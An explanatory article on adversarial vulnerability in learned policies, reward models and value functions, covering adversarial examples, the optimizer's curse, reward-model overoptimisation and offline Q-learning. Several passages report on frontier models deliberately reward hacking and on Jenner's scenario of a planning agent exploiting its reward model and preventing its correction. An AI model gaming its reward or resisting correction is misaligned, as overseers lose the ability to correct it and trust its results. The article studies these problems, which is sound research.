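# Adversarial vulnerability of learned policies and reward models

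## What is an adversarial input, and what do policies, value functions and reward models compute?

Adversarial vulnerability is a weakness of functions learned from data. Such a function may perform well on ordinary inputs, yet someone who searches for an input on which it fails will often find one. Researchers have studied this weakness longest in classifiers, such as spam filters and the neural networks that name the object in a photograph. It takes a different form in systems that act, such as robot controllers and chatbots. Engineers often train these systems to maximise a score, which usually comes from another learned function. If that function scores some inputs far too high, a search for the highest score can find those inputs. The finished system can also have weak points in its own behaviour that an opponent can search for.

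An *adversarial input* is an input, found by optimisation, on which a learned function is badly wrong. The idea is easiest to see in image classifiers, where the search takes a single step.

### The panda

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They shifted each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

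They found the change with a gradient, which is a list of slopes: for each number that goes into a calculation, it gives the rate at which the result rises as that number rises. Training a network means computing the slope of its error with respect to each of its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and moving the weights downhill. Goodfellow and colleagues left the weights alone. They computed the slope of the error with respect to each pixel value and moved the pixels uphill:

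$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In the formula, $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $J$ the error and $\epsilon$ the size of the permitted change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value goes up or down by $\epsilon$.

Changes this small can have a large effect because, as Goodfellow and colleagues explained, their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a classifier computes its score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the products. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, three for each pixel. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising each input by 0.01 where its weight is positive, and lowering it by 0.01 where its weight is negative, adds 0.0001 to the score for each input, or about 15 in total. If the score is the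 natural logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a gibbon, those odds grow by a factor of more than three million.

If a coin flip instead decides whether each input moves up or down by 0.01, the contributions have the same size as before but mostly cancel. Their typical sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is √150,528 × 0.0001, or about 0.04. The earlier change moves the score nearly 400 times as far as this random one, even though both alter every pixel by the same amount.

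So a test with random noise is very weak evidence of what a search will find. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered handwritten digits with the gradient method, one network misclassified 89.4% of them. The same kind of network trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training it on digits altered by the gradient method reduced the error to 17.9%.

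It is more doubtful that the linear sum explains why deep networks are vulnerable. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016) points out that some linear classifiers do not have the problem, and that those which do are fooled by examples that look different from the ones that fool deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's output bends more when an image moves in a straight line in the direction of an attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. A rival account attributes the vulnerability to what classifiers learn. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a blog post, describes an experiment in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier only on adversarial images, such as birds altered until a network classified them as bicycles. The resulting classifier did well on ordinary photographs, so at least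 some of what an attack alters is a real statistical regularity that people don't notice. The arithmetic about optimised and random changes still holds, because it requires only that many small effects can be made to push in the same direction.

Since then, the usual defence has been *adversarial training*, which means finding inputs that fool a model and training it on them. This has helped a good deal, but attacks still reduce accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathered results for 186 adversarially trained classifiers, the newest from 2024. The most robust one on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, correctly classifies 78.80% of unaltered images but 62.12% when an attack may shift each pixel value by up to 4/255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still consider robustness to such small changes a largely unsolved problem.

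### Small changes and free search

The panda attack starts from a real image and stays close to it. Much of the literature builds that restriction into the definition of an adversarial example, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, do not. They count any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, and they sort attacks by the freedom the attacker has. Under the tightest rules the attacker receives an image and may make only changes that no human could detect. Looser rules allow any input that would strike a person as real. Under the loosest the attacker may submit anything whatever, which Gilmer and colleagues call unconstrained input. (The vocabulary is treacherous. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), "unrestricted" examples need no starting image but must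 still look realistic to people.)

Errors are easy to find when any input is allowed. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 samples of pure noise to a network that classified handwritten digits. In 98.35% of cases it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. They also produced particular wrong answers by starting from noise and taking one gradient step towards the category they wanted. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, this worked 75.3% of the time on average.

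Noise is *out-of-distribution* for such a network, meaning unlike its training data. The error that a learned function makes on inputs its training data do not cover is called *extrapolation error*. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow attributes the overconfidence to the near-linear behaviour of networks far from the data. If a score rises as the input changes in some direction, it tends to keep rising even after the picture no longer resembles anything. Networks that respond only near particular stored points made no errors on the noise, but they generalise poorly.

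A classifier that is robust to small changes in an image can still fail on images found by a wider search. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four ImageNet classifiers that adversarial training had made robust to changes of 4/255. They searched the output of an image generator for pictures on which two of these classifiers confidently gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and people had to pick one of their answers. Stronger evidence comes from how often participants agreed with one another. The majority view of the others predicted a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so on most of these pictures at least one robust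 classifier was clearly wrong. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used in the search, agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

An agent that chooses actions by their score is much closer to the free search than to the panda attack. It has no original action to stay close to, and unless its designers add a rule, the highest-scoring action need not resemble any action in the training data. The agent is still constrained by the situation it is in and by its hardware, such as the maximum force of a robot's motors. But a guarantee that covers only inputs very close to familiar ones is of limited use when the agent's search can go beyond them.

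### One chatbot and the functions around it

In a simplified example, a customer writes to a broadband company's chatbot that her connection drops every evening. The chatbot has only three possible replies: ask her which lights are showing on the router, tell her to restart it, or promise her a refund.

A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The chatbot's policy might give 60% probability to the question, 30% to the restart and 10% to the refund. In a real chatbot, the policy is a language model that generates its reply one word fragment at a time, so it spreads its probability over an enormous number of texts.

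The company wants the fault repaired at a reasonable cost. The *true reward* is what the designers want, but they usually cannot measure it for every reply the chatbot might give, so they use learned functions in its place. An *evaluator* is any learned function whose score some process maximises. Two kinds of evaluator matter most.

An *action-value function*, or Q-function, estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation:

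$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s, a\,\big]$$

The situation is $s$, the action is $a$, and $r_0, r_1, r_2$ are the rewards at successive steps if the agent takes $a$ now and follows some fixed policy afterwards. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Asking about the lights repairs nothing, but it can have a high action value because it leads to a diagnosis two messages later. A learner can estimate these values from records of past conversations, and the agent then picks the reply with the highest estimate. If the company's staff hardly ever promised refunds, the records contain almost no evidence about what happens after such a promise, and the estimate for that reply is close to a guess.

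When actions are continuous, such as the forces in a robot's joints, an agent can compute the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action and adjust the action in the direction that increases $Q$. The panda example used the same kind of calculation to adjust pixels.

A *reward model* is a network that learns from human or other judgements to score outcomes or responses. The judgements are often comparisons, since people find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to put a number on either. For a conversation $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, training reduces the loss

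$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. The quantity $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability, according to the model, that a human judge prefers $y_w$. Say the model scores the question about the lights at 1.2 and the refund at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the question is 73%. If the judge does prefer it, the loss is about 0.31. If the judge prefers the refund, the loss is about 1.31, and training pulls the two scores towards each other and eventually past.

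This loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score of 5 has no meaning on its own. It also trains the model only on replies that judges have compared, so the model's scores for any other text are extrapolations.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model of this kind. The chatbot produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable. The model from which this process starts is the *reference policy*, and engineers measure how far the new policy has moved from it with the *KL divergence*:

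$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence compares each reply's new probability with its old one on a logarithmic scale, then averages the result over the replies that the new policy gives. It is zero if the policy is unchanged. Suppose the reference policy is the one above, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If training shifts these to 10%, 10% and 80%, so that the chatbot mostly promises refunds, the divergence is about 1.37. If the chatbot always promises a refund, the divergence is 2.30. That last figure would be 13.8 if the reference policy had given the refund a one-in-a-million chance, and infinite if the reference policy had ruled the refund out. Replies that the reference policy would almost never give therefore raise the divergence sharply, whether they are good or bad.

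### Who does the searching

The chatbot can go wrong through a search in three ways, and evidence about one of them is often weak evidence about the others.

Ordinary training can exploit a reward model's errors without any adversary. For example, the judges may have liked apologetic replies, and the reward model learned to score refunds too highly. RLHF then makes refunds more and more common because it optimises the agent for that faulty score. Past a certain point, the learned score keeps climbing while the true reward stops rising or falls, which is called *overoptimisation*. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the same concern about enormous searches: a function that judges actions correctly on almost all natural inputs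 is still unsafe as the target of a search for unnatural ones. Chance errors alone bias such a search towards options whose scores are too high, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse.

A researcher who has a reward model's weights can also attack it deliberately by searching for text that it scores highly. Such searches have found gibberish with high scores, which shows that the reward model makes errors. Training might still never reach these errors, because a chatbot in training learns only from replies it produces, and a fluent language model may never produce the gibberish.

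Finally, the searcher may be someone who interacts with the policy. Suppose a customer discovers a sequence of complaints after which a company's chatbot always promises a refund. The policy no longer changes, and the customer is maximising his own gain rather than any score of the company's. The panda's attackers could edit pixels directly, but the customer can influence the chatbot's inputs only through his own actions. In games, researchers train an opponent to defeat one fixed agent in this way and call the opponent an *adversarial policy*. A more accurate reward model might not help, because a policy can still be weak in situations that never came up in its training. The order of moves also favours the opponent. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker must commit first, but here the company commits first by releasing a fixed chatbot.

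## Why would maximising a learned score find its errors?

An option can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring option favours overrated options as well as good ones. Suppose the broadband company's chatbot drafts many replies to the customer and sends the one that its reward model scores highest, a method called *best-of-n sampling*. Even if the reward model underrates replies as often as it overrates them, the winning reply will usually be one that it overrates.

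### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They considered decision analysts who estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that anyone who follows the recommendation should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate introduces a bias.

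The simplest example in "The Optimizer's Curse", quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the subject, has three options whose true value is zero. Each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, all of which is error.

A longer list of options makes the winner look better still. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average of the highest of $n$ such errors:

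$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \approx \big(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4$$

If scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good options is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error, and the highest-scoring of a million by about 4.9. Searching a thousand times as many options adds only about 1.6 to the overestimate because extreme draws from a normal distribution are so rare.

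Action-value functions have the same bias. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can stop immediately with a reward of 0, or move to a second state that offers many actions. Each of those actions gives a reward of −0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so stopping is the better choice. But if there are ten actions and the agent has tried each once, the best of the ten results will be about 1.4 on average, so the agent will probably move.

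All this matters less when the options really differ. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler recalculated the three-option example with a fixed gap between each option's true value and the next. With a gap of 1, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of 3 these figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper had put the disappointment at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, so its warning was too mild.)

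### How much of a winning score is real?

With equal true values a search has nothing to gain. Usually it has something to gain, and then part of the winner's high score is deserved. Call an option's true value $V$ and the evaluator's error $Z$, so that its score is $V + Z$. Suppose that $V$ and $Z$ are independent and normal with mean zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the expected true value of an option with score $s$, which in this case is

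$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+Z=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If errors vary as much as true values do, error makes up half of the chosen option's score on average. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3. For the highest-scoring of a million, the averages are 6.9 and 3.4. The average error grows from 2.3 to 3.4, but so does the average true value. A perfect evaluator would choose options with average true values of 3.2 and 4.9, so the noisy one still achieves about 71% of the value available.

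Larger errors make the search inefficient but not harmful. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true values, only a tenth of the winner's score comes from its true value. The highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts then scores 10.3 but has a true value of 1.0, which is a small gain for so many drafts but still better than a random draft.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which here means multiplying each score by the fraction in the formula. This removes the disappointment. It doesn't change the choice if every score is equally reliable, because the order of the options stays the same, but it can when reliability differs. Suppose the reward model gives the advice to restart the router a score of 2, with a typical error of 0.5, and the promise of a refund a score of 3, with a typical error of 2. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, the corrected scores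 are 1.6 and 0.6, and the restart wins. However, the calculation needs the size of the typical error for each reply, which nobody knows for replies unlike any in the training data.

The textbook optimizer's curse is therefore a reason to distrust the winning score, but a rather weak reason to stop searching. Something else must explain why more search sometimes makes outcomes worse. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure the "true" score cheaply. When they optimised against smaller reward models trained on its judgements, in one case by taking the best of up to 60,000 replies, the true score rose at first and then fell. As they point out, this cannot happen under the formula above, because its assumptions imply that a higher learned score always means a higher expected true value.

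### Rare, large errors

One of those assumptions is that extreme errors are extremely rare. Among normal draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. If true values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an option with a score of 8 is nearly nine million times more likely to combine a value of 4 with an error of 4 than a value of 0 with an error of 8. This is why the highest-scoring option in the textbook case is always partly good.

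Errors with *heavy tails*, where extreme values become rare much more slowly, remove that protection. If the tails are heavy enough compared with those of the true values, a very high score most likely comes from a single enormous error, and the highest-scoring option may be no better than one picked at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a penalty on KL divergence does not solve this problem.

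As long as errors are independent of true values, the highest-scoring option is on average no worse than a random one, however the errors are distributed, because a good option needs less luck than a bad one to reach any given score. Search does active harm only if large overestimates tend to go with bad options. This can happen for ordinary reasons. Suppose the judges preferred detailed instructions and the reward model learned to reward detail. A detailed explanation of how to open the router's power supply will then score very well because of the same detail that makes it dangerous.

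Say that one draft in 10,000 is of this kind. It scores above everything else, and its true value is −100. The reward model judges all other drafts without any error, and their true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The results of best-of-n sampling are then:

| Drafts | Chance that a dangerous reply wins | Average true value of the reply sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | −0.01 |
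| 10 | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −6.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −62 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | −100 |

Only the amount of search changes from row to row, but the average improves, levels off and then collapses. Every row uses the same reward model, which scores 9,999 out of 10,000 drafts correctly.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. If the company checked its reward model on 1,000 random drafts, there would be a 90% chance that none of them was dangerous, in which case the model would get a perfect score. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimisation can exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. Researchers often overlook this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which surveys published work on optimised decisions, counts eleven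 papers that tested their prediction model on separate data but used the training model's estimates to report how well the optimised policy would do. It adds that the bias is not limited to neural networks and may be worse for simple linear models.

The table also understates what a directed search can do. Best-of-n sampling finds only what the chatbot would sometimes write anyway. A gradient method follows a slope, as in the panda attack, so it can quickly find an error that is too rare to find by random sampling.

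### Jenner's argument about agents that plan

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, has applied this reasoning to agents that can plan. He makes generous assumptions to isolate the problem. The human labels are perfect but expensive, so the designers train a reward model on a limited number of them. The agent has no hidden goal and simply tries to get a high score from the reward model. The only flaw is that the reward model is wrong about some situations outside its training distribution.

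An agent that learns purely by trial and error has to encounter a situation that the reward model overrates before it can come to prefer it. A planning agent can instead predict where a sequence of actions would lead, score the result with the reward model, and choose a sequence it has never tried. In Jenner's most explicit version, the agent obtains the reward model's weights, uses gradient descent to find situations with extremely high scores, and then looks for actions that bring one of them about. He does not expect agents to follow this exact recipe, but it illustrates how strongly a capable agent could optimise for the score.

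The usual answer is to keep collecting labels while the agent learns, so that people mark down each exploit as it appears and the reward model improves. Jenner agrees that this helps with exploits the agent tries out. But people label a new plan only after the agent has carried it out, which is too late if the plan does immediate and irreversible damage. An agent that understands its own training might also foresee that people will correct the reward model, and work out that it would score higher under the current model by preventing the correction.

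Jenner's best guess is that the problem is serious and needs a deliberate solution, but he says he would not be shocked if it never appeared in practice. Much depends on how many of these situations exist, whether agents can reach them, and whether better reward models eliminate them.

The labels leave a great many situations uncovered. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about $10^{235}$ possible replies of 50 fragments, and Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on at most 90,000 comparisons. Jenner argues that a random function fitted to the training data would probably give some strange input a higher score than any familiar one. Trained networks, unlike random functions, tend to generalise sensibly, which is why they are useful. The digit classifier that confidently classified pure noise as digits suggests that this tendency can't always be trusted, though that was a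 small network from 2014.

It is less clear that the highest-scoring situations would be *bad*. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, and the one where an analogy with images helps least. Jenner thinks most strange states of the world are bad for people, which seems right for states picked at random, but a search for high scores doesn't pick at random. His own analogy gives some support to both sides. When researchers optimise an image to look as much like a Dalmatian as possible to a classifier, the result is not a picture of a dog, but it resembles a Dalmatian more than noise does. A reward model that generalises better might give its highest score to a situation that is odd but acceptable.

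The evidence is mixed on whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reports experiments in four simulated environments with deliberately flawed rewards. More capable agents typically earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. Gao and colleagues compared two language models of different sizes and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model any more than the smaller. They also doubted that any of their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that their results might not extend to models that can.

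Later language models have come closer to Jenner's planner. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a blog post, reports that recent models often reason about how their work will be evaluated and then deliberately take unwanted actions that raise the score, whereas earlier systems found such tricks by accident. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to teach models such tricks through reinforcement learning, which the models learned very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look. The two results are compatible, because trial and error is a slow way to find an exploit that a model rarely tries, and a model that already has the idea of looking for one can skip most of the trial and error. But EleutherAI's rewards came from automatic checkers, so its experiments provide little evidence about how many exploits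 a learned reward model contains.

A policy can reach some distant errors without planning. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contain only cases in which the longer answer is better. Such a model may keep rewarding extra length even when it no longer helps. A policy can then reach absurdly long answers in small steps, each scoring slightly higher than the last. Planning matters most for errors that can't be reached through a series of steps that each raise the score.

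Better generalisation reduces the problem. Gao and colleagues varied the size of their reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and found that the term in their fitted curves responsible for most of the decline shrank smoothly as the models grew. They read this as a steady gain in robustness. A reward model must be more robust against a planning agent, which can search for the worst remaining error across everything it can bring about. Reducing the number of errors helps proportionally against best-of-n sampling, but it helps against an agent that can go straight to an error only if the last serious one within reach disappears or becomes too hard to find.

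### When the argument holds

The number of options the agent can actually reach matters most. If it chooses among three canned replies, the company can read them all in advance and catch even rare errors. With free text or plans of many steps, nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of the options. For a chatbot without planning, the number of reachable options may be far smaller than the number of possible texts.

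To change which option wins, errors also have to be large compared with the real differences between options, at least at the top of the ranking. If one reply is much better than the rest and no available reply is overrated by more than that margin, the best reply wins however long the search goes on. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee this, as the table showed. Some evaluators come close to it by design. A program that checks formal proofs almost never accepts a wrong one, so a mathematician can safely let a machine try billions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a stricter property. A stand-in for the true reward is *unhackable* if raising the stand-in's expected total can never lower the expected true total. They show that leaving some considerations out of the reward and keeping the rest accurate usually fails to achieve this.

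Finally, the harm has to come before the correction. This mostly does not happen in ordinary chatbot training, because the drafts go to a reward model and paid judges, not to customers who might act on them. Gao and colleagues calculated what happens if designers retrain the reward model on fresh judgements at regular intervals. Under simplifying assumptions, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the final true score. Retraining produces this gain by reducing errors on unfamiliar replies, but does not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

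Separately checking the winning option can take even less work. The optimizer's curse biases only the scores used in the selection, so a new, independent judgement of the winner avoids it. In the power supply example, one competent person reading the chosen reply before it is sent would prevent nearly all the damage, even after 100,000 drafts. The check stops working if the agent keeps searching until the reader approves, because the reader is then part of the evaluator and the search will select for the reader's mistakes too. It also fails if the reader cannot tell that a plan is harmful, which is more likely for a long plan by a capable agent than for a paragraph about a router.

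All of these conditions depend on the agent looking for the highest score it can find. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker have proposed that designers avoid building such agents.

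## Does maximising a learned action value select bad actions, and does staying near the data prevent it?

Many widely used reinforcement learning algorithms depend on this kind of search. *Q-learning*, the best known, searches for the highest-scoring action when the agent acts and many thousands of times during training. Researchers have therefore been able to use cheap experiments, mostly with simulated robots, to study how search affects a learned evaluator.

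### How one overestimate spreads

Q-learning works from records of single steps. A record holds a situation $s$, the action $a$ that the agent took, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. From each record the algorithm computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. The target adds the reward from this step to the discounted value of the best action available next. Nobody knows the real value of that next action, so the algorithm uses its own current estimate, a practice known as *bootstrapping*. The agent can then learn from a step without waiting for the episode to end, but the action-value function partly supplies its own training data.

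Suppose two actions are available in the next situation. One is familiar, and the network correctly estimates its value at 5. The other never appears in the data, and the network estimates its value at 10 when it is really 2. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the earlier situation is 0.9 × 10 = 9, when it should be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An agent that acts on these estimates will choose the untried action and receive 2, so the earlier situation is actually worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under its policy.

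One step further back the estimate is 8.1 instead of 4.05, and the error continues to spread along every route that leads to the untried action, even if all the other actions on those routes are common in the data. Underestimates do not spread this way. If the network had valued the untried action at −6, the maximum would have come from another action and the target would have been correct.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe the accumulation with an inequality:

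$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\zeta_k$ is the total error after $k$ rounds of updates, and $\delta_k$ is the new error in round $k$, which arises because the network does not match its targets exactly. If the new error never exceeds $\delta$, the total can grow to at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. This limit is $10\delta$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $100\delta$ when it is 0.99, a common setting. Kumar and colleagues expect the new error to be large for actions outside the data, because training never directly reduces it there.

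The new error may not stay bounded either. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues explain in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) that raising a network's estimate for one action can also raise its estimates for similar actions. Suppose the earlier estimate starts at 4.5, and each increase of 1 raises the untried action's estimate by 0.5. The first update raises the earlier estimate to 9 and the untried action's estimate from 10 to 12.25, so the next target is 11.0. The two estimates eventually settle at about 12.7 and 14.1. If each increase of 1 raised the untried action's estimate by more than 1.11, both would grow without limit.

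### Why an acting agent can recover

An agent that keeps acting can correct this error with one attempt. The overestimate leads it to take the untried action, it receives 2, and the result enters its records. The estimate then falls from 10 towards 2, the maximum becomes 5, and the value of the earlier situation falls back to 4.5. Overestimates can even be useful while the agent is still acting, because they make it explore.

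*Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on a fixed dataset and allows no further attempts. The agent gets no new data to correct the estimate of 10, so it still has that estimate when training ends. Engineers want to use this method where attempts are expensive or dangerous, for example with driving logs or hospital records. Correction by experience is least acceptable in these cases, because a driving agent might have to crash before it corrects an overestimate.

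### Experiments with fixed datasets

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) showed how serious the problem is in practice, using DDPG, a form of Q-learning for continuous actions. A robot can apply far too many combinations of forces to compare them one by one, so DDPG trains a separate policy network to find actions with high estimated value by following the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action.

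The main task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward. Fujimoto and colleagues trained new agents, which never acted during training, from three sources of data:

- a million steps from the whole training of an earlier agent, with heavy random noise added to its actions so that the data covered many situations
- the records of an agent that was still learning, which the new agent received at the same time as the acting agent did, over a million steps
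- a million steps from a fully trained expert.

Each experiment used five random seeds. In all three cases, the new agent performed much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. With the expert's data, it failed to learn the task at all. It soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took, because the network overestimated their value.

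In the most revealing experiment, both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same records, yet the passive agent did worse in every trial. Lack of data can't explain this, since the acting agent learned well from those records. The passive agent probably did worse because the records corrected only the acting agent's mistakes. The acting agent tried the actions it overrated, which added their results to the records, but nobody tried the actions that only the passive agent overrated.

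More data of the same kind does not help much. Kumar and colleagues trained an agent on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agent's real returns were negative while its estimated values were very large, and enlarging the dataset did not close the gap. But ordinary reinforcement learning often did well on data from a policy that acted at random. Fujimoto and colleagues saw the same in two easy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, where DDPG learned from just 5,000 random steps.

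An agent can learn better from random behaviour than from an expert's because random data include bad actions and their results. Expert data contain hardly any mistakes, so they provide little evidence that mistakes are bad. A larger expert dataset mostly adds more examples of actions that were already well covered.

Value estimates can also be wrong for actions in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that when outcomes are partly random, a small sample gives a distorted picture of an action's results. A recorded action may then look good because it happened to turn out well once, and staying near the data does not prevent this kind of error.

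### Actions at the edge of the permitted range

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) trained action-value functions on four datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark collection for offline reinforcement learning. The training target used the next action in the records instead of the maximum over all actions. The experiment trained a policy to choose the actions with the highest values only after the value functions had been trained.

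In the Hopper data, the recorded actions averaged 62% of the largest possible size, and the value-maximising actions averaged 95%. In the other three datasets, one from a robot hand and two from mazes, the recorded actions averaged 81% to 84% and the value-maximising ones 98% or 99%. An action can come this close to the maximum size only if nearly all of the robot's motors are near their limits at once.

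The proposed explanation is that common neural networks become nearly linear outside their training data. An estimated value that is rising at the edge of the data would then keep rising beyond it, so the search for the highest-valued action would continue until it reached the physical limits of the motors. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and often stabilises training, made almost no difference. In the Hopper case it reduced the figure from 95% to 94%.

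This does not quite prove that the chosen actions were bad, because the size of an action is only a rough measure of its distance from the data, and full force is sometimes the right choice. Still, nearly full force on nearly every motor is unlikely to be best in four such different tasks. Training involved no maximum, so the feedback loop between estimates and targets can't have pushed the actions to the edge, and a single search at the end was enough to do so.

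### Keeping the search near the data

If the errors lie mainly in untried actions, one remedy is to exclude those actions from the maximum. Conservative Q-learning instead lowers the scores of actions outside the data. It is hard to decide which actions count as outside the data. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) distinguish constraints based on density, support, samples and neighbourhoods in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

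A *density constraint* keeps the agent's policy $\pi$ as a whole close to the data-generating policy $\beta$. It requires $D(\pi,\beta) \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures the difference between the two policies, such as the KL divergence. One simple method, TD3+BC, adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, so training balances estimated value against imitation.

This is easy to compute, but it ties the agent to the average quality of the data. Suppose the data-generating policy took the best action 1% of the time. A policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of 4.6 from the original, so a tight limit forbids it even if the data show clearly that the action is good. Mao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total reward $\eta$ of a density-constrained policy:

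$$\eta(\pi) \le \eta(\beta) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. The bound is weaker than it looks. At a discount factor of 0.99 it exceeds the highest total reward that any policy could earn unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.000025. The case against density constraints therefore rests mainly on experiments.

A *support constraint* ignores how often the data-generating policy took an action, provided that its probability was above some threshold. Kumar and colleagues define it as

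$$\pi(a \mid s) = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \beta(a \mid s) \le \varepsilon$$

and the Q-learning target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, \beta(a' \mid s') > \varepsilon} Q(s',a')$$

For continuous actions, $\beta$ is a probability density. With a threshold of 0.5%, the agent may always take the action from the last example, although the data-generating policy took it only 1% of the time. In the earlier example with estimates of 5 and 10, the untried action has probability zero, so the maximum covers only the familiar action and the target is 4.5, the correct value.

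Kumar and colleagues illustrate the advantage of a well-chosen constraint with a small grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach the bottom-left corner, but the data come from a policy that heads for the bottom-right corner and only occasionally makes a random move. An agent that imitates this policy misses the goal. Ordinary Q-learning spreads errors from rarely visited squares across the grid. The constraint lets the agent use the occasional moves in the right direction while ignoring moves that almost never appear in the data.

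In practice nobody knows $\beta$, because the dataset contains only samples from it. Methods that aim at a support constraint differ mostly in how they deal with not knowing $\beta$.

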